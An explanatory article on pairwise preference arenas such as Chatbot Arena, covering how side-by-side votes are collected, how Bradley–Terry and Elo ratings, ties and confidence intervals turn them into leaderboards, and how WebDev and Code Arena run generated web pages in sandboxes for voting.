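# Pairwise preference arenas: how people compare AI outputs side by side, and how far their votes can be trusted

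## What is a pairwise preference arena, and why ask people to compare?

A pairwise preference arena is a website where people see two AI outputs made from the same prompt and vote on which is better. Each comparison, including the prompt, both outputs and the vote, is called a battle. Operators collect thousands or millions of battles. Some use them to rank models publicly, and some use them to train new models to produce outputs people like.

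The best-known arena, Chatbot Arena, began in 2023 as a university project to compare large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It is now a company called Arena, and the format has spread from chat to images, video, web pages and games.

### A battle from the prompt to the reveal

A battle in Chatbot Arena starts with an empty text box, where the visitor can type anything, such as a request for a cover letter, a bug to fix or a riddle. In *Chatbot Arena*, the builders' own description of the platform, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain why they don't supply prompts. People have more reason to take part when they can use free models on their own problems, and the prompts they bring resemble real use. Fresh prompts also get around a weakness of ordinary benchmarks, most of which are fixed lists of questions with known answers. These lists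 are cheap to run and repeatable, but over time the questions leak into training data, and many open-ended requests have no correct answer to check against. A prompt written a minute ago is much less likely to have leaked, though visitors can still paste in old ones.

The platform then picks two models without the visitor's input. If visitors chose, famous models would probably get most of the votes and obscure ones would get too few to rank. Chiang and colleagues gave more battles to pairs of models that perform about equally well, because the order of those pairs is the hardest to determine. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study based on the platform's votes, the odds of drawing a given model also change as models join and leave.

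Two answers appear side by side, labeled "Model A" and "Model B" so that visitors don't vote for a brand. An answer can still reveal the model by naming it or its maker, so Chiang and colleagues used a keyword filter to remove conversations containing words such as "GPT" or "Anthropic". Visitors who can't decide may send further messages to both models before voting. Few seem to send many, as the average comparison in the data up to January 2024 lasted 1.3 turns.

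The visitor has four buttons: "A is better", "B is better", "tie", and "both are bad". The last two are both ties, since neither model gets the vote, but a visitor may choose "tie" when both answers are excellent and "both are bad" when both are useless.

The site shows the models' names only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, a vote counts towards the official ranking only if the voter cast it while the models were anonymous. Learning which model they preferred gives visitors something in return for voting, but it also means they can no longer judge that pair anonymously. The site therefore draws two new models after each vote, even when the visitor stays in the same chat, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, a help page from November 2026. People who would rather pick their own models can use a separate "Side by Side" mode. Arena keeps those votes for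 research but leaves them out of the ranking.

### Why a comparison and not a score

When people are asked to mark a single answer out of ten, they use the marks differently. One person's seven is another's nine, and the same person may be harsher on some days than on others. A firm with twenty raters can train them to use a shared rubric, but Chiang and colleagues had tens of thousands of strangers and saw no practical way to do that. Asking people to compare two answers avoids much of the problem, because a harsh judge is harsh to both.

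There is a respectable argument for asking people to give marks instead. A mark between 0 and 100 carries far more information than a choice between two things, which is a single bit. Sorting the marks also gives the comparisons, whereas one comparison isn't enough to recover the marks. By this argument, asking for marks should never do worse than asking for comparisons.

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested this in seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Each experiment had 100 participants, randomly assigned either to give each item a number or to say which item in each pair had the higher number. The researchers then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors in both groups. For taglines and search results, which had no correct answer, they counted how often participants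 disagreed.

| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
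| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of image search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing was faster and produced less error every time. Shah and colleagues suggest that people compare two things directly, without first scoring each in their heads. Comparing is a different and easier mental act, so sorting separate scores doesn't reproduce people's direct comparisons well.

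The tasks closest to an arena vote are the taglines and the search results, because both are matters of judgement. Comparison improved accuracy by only two points on the taglines and five on the search results. The big gains came when people estimated physical or geographical quantities. The times may also somewhat overstate the speed advantage of comparison, because they cover a whole task, and putting the same questions into pairs probably left people with fewer answers to give. The experiments therefore support comparison for subjective work, but less strongly than it first appears from the table.

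In the same paper, Shah and colleagues work out how each method's error changes with the number of judgements. Suppose there are *d* items and *n* judgements, each with random noise of standard deviation σ. With scores, the average squared error per item is *d*σ²/*n*. With comparisons it is also proportional to *d*σ²/*n*, but the constant is different and σ is the noise of comparing rather than scoring. A larger sample therefore doesn't by itself favour either method. Comparison is better when its noise is low enough, and Shah and colleagues advise checking this with a small trial on items whose true values are known. Their bounds for comparisons get looser when items can be very far apart in quality. If one item already beats another 99 times in 100, widening the gap in quality barely changes that probability, so it takes a great many votes to estimate the gap. This is another reason for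 an arena to favour close matches.

As the number of items grows, comparing every pair soon takes far more judgements than scoring each item. In *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars* (2016), an experiment in which crowd workers rated ten popular paintings, star ratings took ten judgements per person, while covering every pair took 45. Fifty models make 1,225 pairs. But people don't have to compare every pair. *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error* (2023) combined randomly chosen pairs with a simple version of Elo, the rating system from chess. With this method, the number of comparisons required for a given quality grew only a little faster than the number of items, whereas the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of items.

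### Thurstone's handwriting specimens

In 1927 Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, explained in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* how to use comparisons to build a scale for qualities that can't be measured directly, such as the excellence of handwriting or of children's drawings. He started from the premise that people are inconsistent, so someone shown the same two specimens on different days may choose differently. He took this to mean that a specimen produces a slightly different impression each time, scattered around a typical one.

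The inconsistency is what makes measurement possible. If two specimens are nearly equal in quality, their scattered impressions overlap and the votes split close to half and half. If they are far apart, the overlap is small and one wins nearly always. Thurstone ran this backwards, from the split to the distance. In his simplest case, where every specimen's impressions scatter equally widely and independently, the formula is

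S₁ − S₂ = √2 · x₁₂

S₁ and S₂ are the positions of the two specimens on the scale. x₁₂ is the number of standard deviations that corresponds, on a normal curve, to the share of judgements in favour of specimen 1. An even split gives x₁₂ = 0 and no distance. A 75% share gives x₁₂ = 0.67 and a distance of about 0.95, where one unit is the standard deviation of a single specimen's impressions. A 90% share gives a distance of about 1.81. Arena uses a similar formula, the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength and uses the difference between two models' strengths to calculate the chance that one beats the other.

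Arenas depart from several conditions Thurstone set for his method. He wanted the experimenter to specify first which quality people should judge. Chatbot Arena asks only which answer is better, so one voter may reward accuracy and another a friendly tone. His basic version didn't allow "equal" verdicts, but arenas do. He was also uneasy about pooling many judges. When one person judges repeatedly, the bell-shaped scatter is part of how he defined the scale. For a crowd judging handwriting, it is an assumption, and he thought it safe only "if the group is not split in some curious way". It would not be safe for a public divided between people who prefer long answers and people who prefer short ones.

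A single vote records which output someone preferred, but not by how much. With many votes, the formula can estimate a distance between two models, but that distance reflects how reliably people prefer one output, which is not quite the same as how much better it is. If two models gave identical answers, except that one always left in a glaring typo, nearly everybody would vote against the typo. The gap on the scale would be huge, though the difference in usefulness would be small.

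The scale also has no natural zero. Thurstone picked one specimen as his origin and called the choice arbitrary. Chiang and colleagues similarly fix one model's strength at zero, because adding the same amount to every strength leaves all the predictions unchanged. A leaderboard can therefore rank models without showing whether even the top one does the job. "Both are bad" votes give some of this information about individual battles, so a designer who cares whether outputs are usable has good reason to count them separately.

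### Rankings, training data and the people who vote

Chatbot Arena collected votes to rank models, but AI developers were already collecting the same kind of vote to train their models. Developers usually use the votes to train a reward model, which predicts how well people would like a given output. They then train an LLM to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. They need the reward model because training requires far more judgements than people could supply by hand.

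Ranking models and training a reward model require different data. To rank models, an operator must know which model wrote each answer and must spread battles over enough pairs to link all the models together. A reward model learns from the prompt, the two answers and the choice between them, and doesn't need the models' names. For training, the prompts and answers need to cover the situations where the new model will be used.

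The voters differ too. Chatbot Arena relies on volunteers, who bring their own prompts and get free access to the models in return. Developers who want training data often pay people and give them assignments. Chiang and colleagues compared their data with HH, a collection of preference votes that the AI company Anthropic gathered from paid workers and published in 2022. HH held 338,704 conversations from 143 people, or roughly 2,400 per person, all in one language. Chatbot Arena had 243,329 conversations from 90,051 people, or fewer than three per person, in 149 languages.

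An employer can train 143 people, check their work and dismiss the careless, but a reward model built on their votes learns the tastes of only those 143 people. A volunteer crowd is far more varied, and each volunteer knows what they wanted from the prompt because they wrote it. But the operator hardly knows who the volunteers are, and three votes each give it little evidence of whether any one of them is careful. Paid judgement is nonetheless the bigger business. Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, an investment research report, put annualized revenue in June 2026 at about $2 billion for Mercor, which recruits people to produce and judge training data, among other services, and at $100 million for Arena.

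A volunteer's vote can now help both to rank models and to improve them. Arena's *How It Works* tells visitors that their votes shape the leaderboards and that the company shares some of their feedback with developers to help them build better models. Developers also enter unreleased models in battles under codenames. Google, for example, tested its image model Gemini 2.5 Flash Image on Arena as "Nano-Banana".

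### From LMSYS to Arena

The research group LMSYS created Chatbot Arena. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critical study of the ranking, traces the group to a collaboration between Berkeley, Stanford, UC San Diego, Carnegie Mellon and MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi. LMSYS had built its own chatbot, Vicuna, and used GPT-4 to grade it. In their launch post, *Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) wrote that this approach offered no good way to keep adding models and updating their ratings. The post, published on 3 May 2023, included the first leaderboard, which was based on about a week of votes and ranked Vicuna first.

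By January 2024 the site had collected about 240,000 votes on some 50 models. LMSYS (2024) later counted more than 800,000 votes on more than 90 models. The project then moved to its own website under the name LMArena, run by researchers at Berkeley, and in April 2025 it announced its three-millionth vote. That same month, the founders set up a company, Arena Intelligence Inc., and promised that the platform would stay neutral, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation platform LMArena is becoming a real startup* (2025).

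The company raised $100 million in May 2025 at a valuation of $600 million, according to PYMNTS's *Chatbot Arena Raises $100 Million for Platform That Compares AI Models*. In September it began selling evaluations to businesses and AI developers, so some of the companies whose models it ranks can also be its customers. In January 2026 it dropped the "LM" from its name and became Arena, saying it had outgrown language models, and reported more than 5 million monthly users in 150 countries. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports two further rounds: $150 million in January at a $1.7 billion valuation, and $200 million in October at $3.1 billion.

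The latest figures for the platform's size come from *$100M in eight months*, a June 2026 post by its chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos. He counted more than 82 million votes, 700 million conversations and 10 million monthly visitors. The number of votes had grown about 27-fold in fourteen months, but there were more than eight conversations for every vote, partly because Arena also lets people chat with a single model and offers no vote there.

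Arena now has separate leaderboards for text, search, documents, questions about images, image generation and editing, and several kinds of video. On another, WebDev, people compare working web pages, and a newer one covers agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks. Other companies run arenas too. Design Arena describes itself on Y Combinator's site as a crowdsourced benchmark for AI-generated design, and Sacra's *Design Arena* lists websites, mobile apps, games, slide decks, logos, images, video and voice clips among the things its visitors compare. The site draws four models at random, and the visitor ranks them from first to fourth through a series of pairwise choices. Voters have to run, play or watch many of these outputs before they can judge them.

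## How do votes become a ranking?

An obvious way to rank models is to work out what share of its battles each one wins. This is unfair when models face different opponents, because a mediocre model could top the list by meeting weak ones. Most arenas avoid the problem with the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates all the models' strengths together and so allows for the opponents each one has faced. On the rating scale that Arena uses, the formula is

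P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

R_A and R_B are the two ratings, and only the gap between them matters.

| Rating gap | 0 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the higher-rated model wins | 50% | 51% | 57% | 64% | 76% | 91% |

The rating scale comes from chess, where a 400-point lead means ten expected wins for every loss. A ten-point lead means winning only about 51 battles in 100, though it can look decisive on a leaderboard.

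### Three models, fitted by hand

Suppose that models A, B and C have each met 150 times, with no ties.

| Pair | Result | Share won by the first model | Share predicted after fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 105–45 | 70% | 67% |
| B against C | 105–45 | 70% | 67% |
| A against C | 115–35 | 77% | 80% |

A has 220 wins in all, B has 150 and C has 80. The calculation is easier by hand if each model has a positive strength *s*, so that A beats B with probability s_A / (s_A + s_B). A model's rating is then 400 × log₁₀(s), plus any constant. The best-fitting strengths make every model's expected number of wins equal its actual number.

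The calculation of these strengths starts with each one set to 1. For each model, it divides the number of battles against each opponent by the sum of the two models' strengths, then adds up the results. The model's new strength is its number of wins divided by that total. In the first round, A gets 220 / (150/2 + 150/2) = 1.47, B gets 1.00 and C gets 0.53, a ratio of about 2.8 to 1.9 to 1. A second round gives 3.5 to 2.0 to 1, and further rounds settle at 4 to 2 to 1.

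We can check this by calculating the expected wins. With strengths of 4, 2 and 1 and 150 battles per pair, A should win two thirds of its battles with B and four fifths of those with C, for a total of 100 + 120 = 220 wins. B should win 50 + 100 = 150, and C should win 50 + 30 = 80. Doubling the strength adds 400 × log₁₀(2), or about 120 points, to the rating, so if B is at 1,000, A is at 1,120 and C is at 880.

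A 70% share corresponds to a gap of 147 points, so the first two results alone would put A 294 points above C and imply that A wins 84% of their battles. A actually won 77%. No set of three ratings can reproduce all three results, so the fit is a compromise that misses each one by about three percentage points.

An arena with hundreds of models does the same thing by computer. Chiang and colleagues choose the strengths that minimise cross-entropy, a penalty that is larger when the formula gave a low probability to the vote people cast. For this table, the method also gives 4 to 2 to 1.

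### Why Chatbot Arena dropped Elo updates

Chatbot Arena began with a different method, Elo, which adjusts two ratings after every battle:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The expected result is the probability from the formula above, and K sets how far one battle can move a rating. In December 2023 Chiang and colleagues explained that this method suits chess better than AI models. Chess players improve and decline, so recent games should count for more, and clubs around the world can update ratings without a central record of every game.

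For a model that doesn't change, the extra weight on recent battles is a flaw. Suppose two models, A and B, start level, K is 32, and each wins ten of their twenty battles. If A wins the first ten and B the last ten, B finishes about 130 points ahead, and reversing the order puts A ahead by the same margin. A joint fit to all twenty votes rates them equally in either order. The order of real votes matters too. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (bryanyzhu, 2024) describes a demonstration in which Chatbot Arena's ratings shifted substantially when the matches ran in reverse.

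A smaller K steadies the ratings, but new models take a long time to reach their proper place. For a while the team ran Elo on 1,000 random orderings of the votes and combined the results. The ratings were steady, but the confidence intervals were too wide because they included variation from Elo itself. Switching to a joint Bradley–Terry fit left the ratings and the order almost unchanged and made the intervals more accurate.

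The joint fit assumes that each model stays the same, but companies can change a hosted model without notice, so the team began rating dated versions separately. GPT-4's March 2023 version scored 1201 and its June version 1152, a gap that implies the March version would win about 57% of battles between them. The team wasn't sure the newer version was worse, because the voters might have changed over the summer and the March version had left the site before many rivals arrived. The team brought the March version back, and after about 1,000 new votes it was still doing well.

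### How certain is a rating?

If two models of exactly equal strength meet 1,000 times without a tie, the share that one of them wins has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or 1.6 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so for an observed share of 50% it runs from 46.9% to 53.1%. Converting 53.1% into rating points gives 400 × log₁₀(0.531/0.469), so the margin is about 22 points either way. Halving that margin takes four times as many votes, and narrowing it to five points takes about 18,500 votes on this one pair.

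When many models share a leaderboard, their ratings depend on each other, which makes the uncertainty in each rating harder to calculate. Arena used to estimate it with the bootstrap, which meant drawing a new set of votes at random from the real ones, with repeats allowed, refitting the ratings, and doing this many times to see how much they moved. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records a switch in July 2025 to a direct formula that gives nearly the same intervals with much less computing.

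Chiang and colleagues had already argued for a formula of this kind, called a sandwich estimate, because it stays valid when the Bradley–Terry model doesn't describe the votes exactly. In that case, though, the interval surrounds the model's best-fitting rating, which may still fit the votes poorly. Intervals also account only for chance variation in which votes were collected, so careless voters or an unrepresentative crowd can move a rating without widening its interval.

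Ranks are less certain than ratings. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which introduces the company's open-source ranking code, lists the top ten models in a set of votes released in July 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a rating of 1124, and no other model's interval overlapped its interval of 1118 to 1131. Grok 4 was third at 1093, but its interval was wider, from 1078 to 1108.

Since November 2025, Arena has shown a "rank spread" beside each model's position. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals extend above the bottom of its own. Among those ten models, Gemini 2.5 Pro's spread includes only first place, while Grok 4's runs from second to eighth. The rule is cautious, since two models' intervals can overlap slightly even when the votes show a difference between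 them.

Rank spreads can be very wide on leaderboards with few votes. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top model on Arena's mathematics leaderboard in October 2026 had a rank spread of 1 to 29.

### Choosing which pairs to show

Besides favouring close matches, Chiang and colleagues developed a more exact rule, which picks each pair with a probability proportional to how much one more vote would narrow its confidence interval. The interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of votes, so, other things being equal, the 101st vote on a pair narrows it about a thousand times as much as the 10,001st.

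They tested the rule in a simulation based on about 213,000 real votes. To estimate every pair's win rate to a set precision, random sampling needed 6,800 votes and their rule needed 4,400, about a third fewer. To estimate the ratings used for a leaderboard, random sampling needed 17,200 votes and their rule needed 16,400, only about 5% fewer.

Arena's current rule for choosing which models appear has more to do with fairness and keeping visitors happy. As of April 2026, its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, normally gives public models an equal chance of appearing, with extra battles for new and leading models. A model needs at least 1,000 votes, and usually more, before it joins the leaderboard.

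Uneven sampling can change the ratings even if everyone's preferences stay the same. In the three-model example, if nobody had compared A with C, the fit would have matched both 70% results exactly and put A 294 points above C. With all three pairs, it put A 241 points above C. Sargent and colleagues point out that when the formula doesn't fit exactly, the choice of pairs can change the order of the models as well as the gaps between them, and collecting more votes doesn't fix this.

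The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports a related weakness, which researchers found when they tested several rating systems against votes they had held back. Bradley–Terry was accurate only when the models had similar numbers of comparisons. Glicko, a relative of Elo that also tracks how uncertain each rating is, gave the most consistent results, especially when those numbers were uneven.

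Arena reweights the votes so that each pair of models has the same influence on the fit, however often the two have met. If one pair has met 10,000 times and another 100 times, each vote on the rarer pair can count 100 times as much. This widens the confidence intervals, because a few votes carry a lot of weight. Arena says the reweighting keeps its scores unbiased "no matter how the sampling probabilities are set".

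Weighting can correct for how often each pair is shown only if every pair has some chance of appearing, because the weight is one divided by that chance. A model that left the site in March is never shown alongside one that arrived in June, so there are no votes between them to weight. Comparing them then depends entirely on shared opponents and on the ranking formula being right.

Sargent and colleagues propose using an AI judge's predictions on many prompts that nobody has voted on, and correcting the judge's bias with the human votes. In experiments on artificial data, this cut the cost of an evaluation by up to 53%. Unless the judge is perfect, however, the platform must keep showing some pairs at random.

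### What to do with a tie

The basic formula allows only a win or a loss, but ties make up a large share of arena votes. Suppose A and B are compared 100 times. A wins 40, B wins 20, and 40 are ties.

| Treatment | What goes into the fit | A's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the ties | 40–20 | 120 points |
| Count each tie as half a win for both | 60–40 | 70 points |
| Model ties separately (Rao–Kupper) | 40 wins, 20 losses, 40 ties | 85 points |

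Dropping ties is simple, but it can exaggerate small differences. If two models tie 90 times in 100 and split the rest 7–3, dropping the ties gives one model a 70% win rate and a lead of 147 points, although visitors could hardly tell the two apart. Counting each tie as half a win for each model gives 52–48 and a lead of 14 points.

Chatbot Arena began counting a tie as half a win for each model when it moved to the joint fit. *SciArena* (2025), which describes an arena for questions about scientific papers, does the same by duplicating every vote and counting each tie once for each side. Since May 2026, Arena has also counted votes from battles it inserts into ordinary single-model chats. In these battles, visitors can choose A, choose B or skip, with no option to declare a tie, and Arena discards the skips.

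The Rao–Kupper model keeps ties as a third outcome. It adds one number, λ, which makes outright wins harder:

P(A wins) = s_A / (s_A + λ·s_B)

P(B wins) = s_B / (s_B + λ·s_A)

The remaining probability goes to a tie. When λ is 1 there are no ties, and in the example λ is about 2.4. Modelling ties doesn't necessarily improve the ratings. *Polyrating* (2024) compared several formulas on Chatbot Arena votes not used to fit them. Plain Bradley–Terry did almost exactly as well as Davidson's tie model, and Rao–Kupper did worst.

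Counting a tie as half a win for each model treats it as evidence that the two are about equally good. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ask whether a tie instead suggests that the prompt was easy. If someone asks for the capital of France, a strong model and a weak one will both answer correctly, so the tie gives little information about the difference between them.

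Tang and colleagues took three sets of votes from Chatbot Arena, covering 106,000 battles between text models, 24,000 between models that search the web and 30,000 about images. Between 30% and 40% of the votes were ties. Going through each set in date order, the researchers predicted every result from the current ratings and then updated them. They ran each of four rating systems twice, once updating the ratings after ties and once ignoring ties.

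Ignoring ties improved the predictions in 11 of the 12 combinations, even though the systems still had to predict ties. The average gain was small, from 0.5% to 3% depending on the system. With Bradley–Terry on the search votes, for example, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Leaving out the same number of votes at random made no difference, so the gain didn't come simply from using less data.

GPT-4.1 also scored 3,000 prompts from 0 to 5 for difficulty and for subjectivity. The easiest prompts were 1.37 times as likely as others to end in a tie, and the most objective ones 1.35 times. The gap between the two models' ratings had little effect on ties, which were slightly rarer only in the 10% of battles with the widest gaps.

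Tang and colleagues' results are decent evidence that many ties come from the prompt. They are weaker evidence for dropping ties from Arena's leaderboard, because the study updated ratings one battle at a time, while Arena fits all its ratings together. The weak link between ties and rating gaps may also be partly due to sampling, since a platform that favours close matches produces few very uneven ones.

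"Both are bad" votes need separate thought. Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, extend Rao–Kupper with an imaginary bad model whose strength is fixed at 1. The chance of a "both are bad" vote is then

1 / (1 + s_A + s_B)

Two models with strengths of 1 would get this verdict a third of the time, and two with strengths of 9 would get it about 5% of the time. The verdict gives the scale a fixed point that it otherwise lacks, so a model's strength partly indicates whether its answers are any good.

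### Can one number describe a model?

All these methods give each model a single strength, so if A is stronger than B and B is stronger than C, A must be stronger than C. Votes don't have to follow this rule. Suppose visitors send equal numbers of three kinds of prompt, and the better model on each kind always wins.

| Prompts | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | A | B | C |
| Essays | B | C | A |
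| Translation | C | A | B |

A beats B on code and translation, so it wins two thirds of their battles. B beats C on code and essays, and C beats A on essays and translation, each also by two to one. Each ranking in the table is consistent, but together they form a cycle. To fit it, the Bradley–Terry model would need R_A > R_B > R_C > R_A, which is impossible. With equal numbers of battles, it rates all three the same and predicts a 50% win rate in every pair, when the stronger model in each pair actually wins 67% of the time. More votes would narrow the confidence intervals without correcting this error.

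Uneven sampling makes this worse. If the arena rarely showed A against C and didn't reweight the votes to compensate, votes on the other two pairs would largely determine the scores and put A about 240 points above C. That gap implies that A wins 80% of its battles with C, but it actually loses two thirds of them. If a different pair were rare, a different model would rank first.

The three rankings could also belong to three groups of voters. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), a study of choices made by AI models, traces the idea that consistent preferences can combine into a cycle to Ramon Llull. He wrote about church elections in the thirteenth century. Cycles can also arise when different qualities decide different comparisons, as *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes. A voter might choose between A and B on accuracy, between B and C on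 clarity, and between C and A on length.

Some formulas can represent cycles. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes one that gives each answer a list of numbers instead of a single score, so that A can have an advantage over B, B over C and C over A. This may help in training a model, but it doesn't produce an obvious order for a leaderboard.

The more practical reply is to publish several rankings, since it is easy to find topics where a model's lead differs widely. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with an open model, Llama 2, on 30 prompts from each of several topics, with another AI model as judge. GPT-4 won 97% of the time on programming games in Python and 53% on film recommendations. Thirty prompts is a small sample, but the difference is too large to be luck. Taken at face value, those win rates put GPT-4 ahead by about 585 rating points on programming games and 23 on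 film recommendations.

Arena already has many such rankings. In November 2025 it introduced one for expert-level prompts, which were 5.5% of the total, and eight for occupational fields such as law and medicine. In February 2026 it split its web development leaderboard between pages written as a single HTML document and larger applications with many files.

Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* that a single ranking hides a great deal. They fitted separate rankings to groups within 89,000 Arena votes and found that models' ratings were much further apart within one language than in the overall ranking. Grok 4 was in the top five overall but last of 52 models in the Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic and Hebrew.

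Some of their evidence is weaker than it looks. They accepted groups of as few as 50 votes, and fitting 52 models to 50 votes produces widely spread ratings even if everyone has the same taste. They also judged the rankings on the same votes used to fit them. They stress that most decisive votes "cancel", meaning another vote on the same pair went the other way, but this happens whenever two models are close. For example, if a pair splits 60–40, 80% of the votes cancel. Differences between languages are likely real, but votes not used in the fit would measure them better.

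Dividing votes into categories also leaves few votes in each. Frick and colleagues estimate that a stable ranking takes 3,000 to 5,000 votes. Only 0.6% of Chatbot Arena's prompts concern SQL, a language for querying databases, so ranking models on SQL would take around a million votes across all topics, and ranking them on anything narrower is impractical.

Prompt-to-Leaderboard instead trains a language model to predict a complete set of Bradley–Terry strengths for each prompt. The researchers take an existing model, replace the part that produces words with one that produces a number for each of 130 AI models, and train it on up to 1.5 million votes. It learns to predict from the prompt alone, without the answers, which AI models people tend to prefer on that kind of request, so votes on other coding questions can inform its predictions for a question about SQL. To rank AI models for a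 whole category, the researchers combine the predictions for its prompts, and 100 to 250 prompts are enough to come close to the ranking from thousands of votes.

Prompt-to-Leaderboard tested its method on 41,507 votes kept out of training. The ordinary leaderboard predicted these votes somewhat better than a coin toss, and the best version of the method improved on the leaderboard by several times that margin. This is stronger evidence that the best model depends on the prompt than Moondra and colleagues have.

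Then they built a router, which sends each prompt to the model with the highest predicted strength, and entered it in Chatbot Arena as if it were a model. In January 2025 it came first with a score of 1389, against 1364 for the best single model available to it. A 25-point lead means winning about 54% of battles, so choosing a model for each prompt helped a little. It helped more where models were weakest, with the router leading by 51 points when each was scored on its worst category. Larger versions of the router scored lower than the one that came first, which the researchers think may be due to chance.

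Rankings by prompt can resolve the cycle in the table, because each kind of prompt gets its own consistent order. They can't resolve a cycle caused by voters who disagree about the same prompt, because Prompt-to-Leaderboard still gives each model one strength per prompt. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports a proof that, when people's tastes differ, comparisons of two answers aren't enough to recover the mix of tastes, and that people would have to rank three or more. Design Arena collects that kind of data by having each visitor rank four outputs.

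## How are two generated web pages run side by side in a browser?

A web page must run before anyone can judge it. An arena can simply display two text answers side by side, but for web pages it must also install the code, serve the pages and display them safely in the voter's browser. Any of these steps can fail or change what the voter sees, in which case the vote reflects the arena's setup as well as the model.

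### A chess game in WebDev Arena

The team behind Chatbot Arena launched WebDev Arena in December 2024. In 2025, Arena described what happened after a visitor entered a prompt such as "Build a simple chess game".

Two models received the prompt along with the same system prompt (standing instructions from the operator). Arena used the system prompt to tell each model that it was an expert engineer and designer, promise a $1 million tip for good work, and require a single file written with React, TypeScript and Tailwind, three popular tools for building websites. The programmer Simon Willison observed in *WebDev Arena*, a blog post from the month of the launch, that the site was really a benchmark for those three tools.

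Each model returned its work in a fixed form with fields for the code, a plan, a title, any extra packages the program needed and the command to install them. A model building a chess game might list chess.js, a package that contains the rules. Some models had no built-in way to follow such a form, so they wrote their code freely and a smaller model then copied it into the form. Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* identifies the smaller model as GPT-4.1-mini.

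Arena then started a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, for each of the two outputs. Code that crashes or misbehaves inside one can't reach the other output or the arena's own servers. Arena rented the machines from E2B. Tizkova (2025), in *How Arena Collaborated with E2B to Build LLM Web Development Evals*, an article on E2B's site, says each machine started in about 150 milliseconds and more than 50,000 users had soon started over 230,000 of them.

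On each machine, the install command fetched the packages. Next.js, a framework for React websites, then built the site from the code and served it. The visitor saw two iframes, which are web pages embedded in another page, and each loaded the site from a different machine. The machines delivered the chess games, but the games ran on the visitor's computer, where the visitor could play both and vote.

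Arena tested several models with and without the form, and all of them scored between 13 and 89 points higher without it. With an 89-point gap, the better version would win about five battles in eight. A rating on WebDev Arena therefore measured a model together with the software around it. Arena now adds labels such as "codex-harness" to some leaderboard entries to show which software ran the model.

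### What people asked for and how they voted

Arena reports more than 80,000 votes in one part of its account and 103,096 in another. A large share came from people who had clicked on a sample prompt on the main screen. When Arena removed the duplicates, the total fell by about 40%, to 61,473, but only a few models changed rank. Website design was the largest category of prompts, at 15.3%, followed by games at 12.1% and copies of existing sites at 11.6%.

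Ties made up 26% of the votes, against 35% in Chatbot Arena, and Arena concluded that web apps were easier to tell apart than chat answers. The breakdown of the ties supports this, since "both bad" accounted for 18% of all votes, leaving only about 8% for ties in which voters didn't reject both apps. Arena attributes many of the "both bad" votes to technical failures, mainly from Llama 3.1, such as packages that wouldn't install or code that wouldn't compile.

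### Code Arena

In November 2025 Arena moved the leaderboard to a successor, Code Arena, where models work in steps. According to Arena's launch announcement, the models have tools to create, read and edit files and to run commands. Visitors can watch the models build the two sites, then use the finished sites, read the code and ask for changes. Arena logs every step and saves copies of the files.

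According to the announcement, voters are meant to assess whether the app works, whether it is easy to use, whether it matches the request and how it looks, but they still express all of this in a single choice. Arena started Code Arena with an empty leaderboard and left out the votes from WebDev Arena, because people had cast them under different conditions.

LMArena's *WebDev Leaderboard* showed 95,449 votes on 34 models on 9 January 2026. By 19 June, Arena had 391,241 votes on 90 models.

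In May 2026 Arena sorted more than 250,000 Code Arena prompts into seven categories. The most common, at about 29%, was a page modelled on a known product or site, such as a Windows 95 desktop with draggable windows. Simulations made up about 15%. Marketing sites, dashboards and consumer apps were gaining share, while games and simulations were losing it. A prompt can belong to several of these categories, so the percentages aren't comparable with those from WebDev Arena.

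The apps have also become harder to judge at a glance. Since July 2026, Code Arena has let models build apps with databases, user accounts and connections to outside services. One of Arena's examples is a members-only shop where a voter has to log in before seeing any products. A newer leaderboard, listed in Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* for 24 November 2026, ranks models on battles where the voter asked for something in 3D.

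### Design Arena's four-way contests

According to Design Arena's *Methodology*, a visitor ranks four outputs in five battles. The visitor compares A with B, then C with D. The two winners then face each other, as do the two losers, and a fifth battle decides second and third place. Each choice counts as one vote in a Bradley–Terry ranking. A backup model also receives the prompt.

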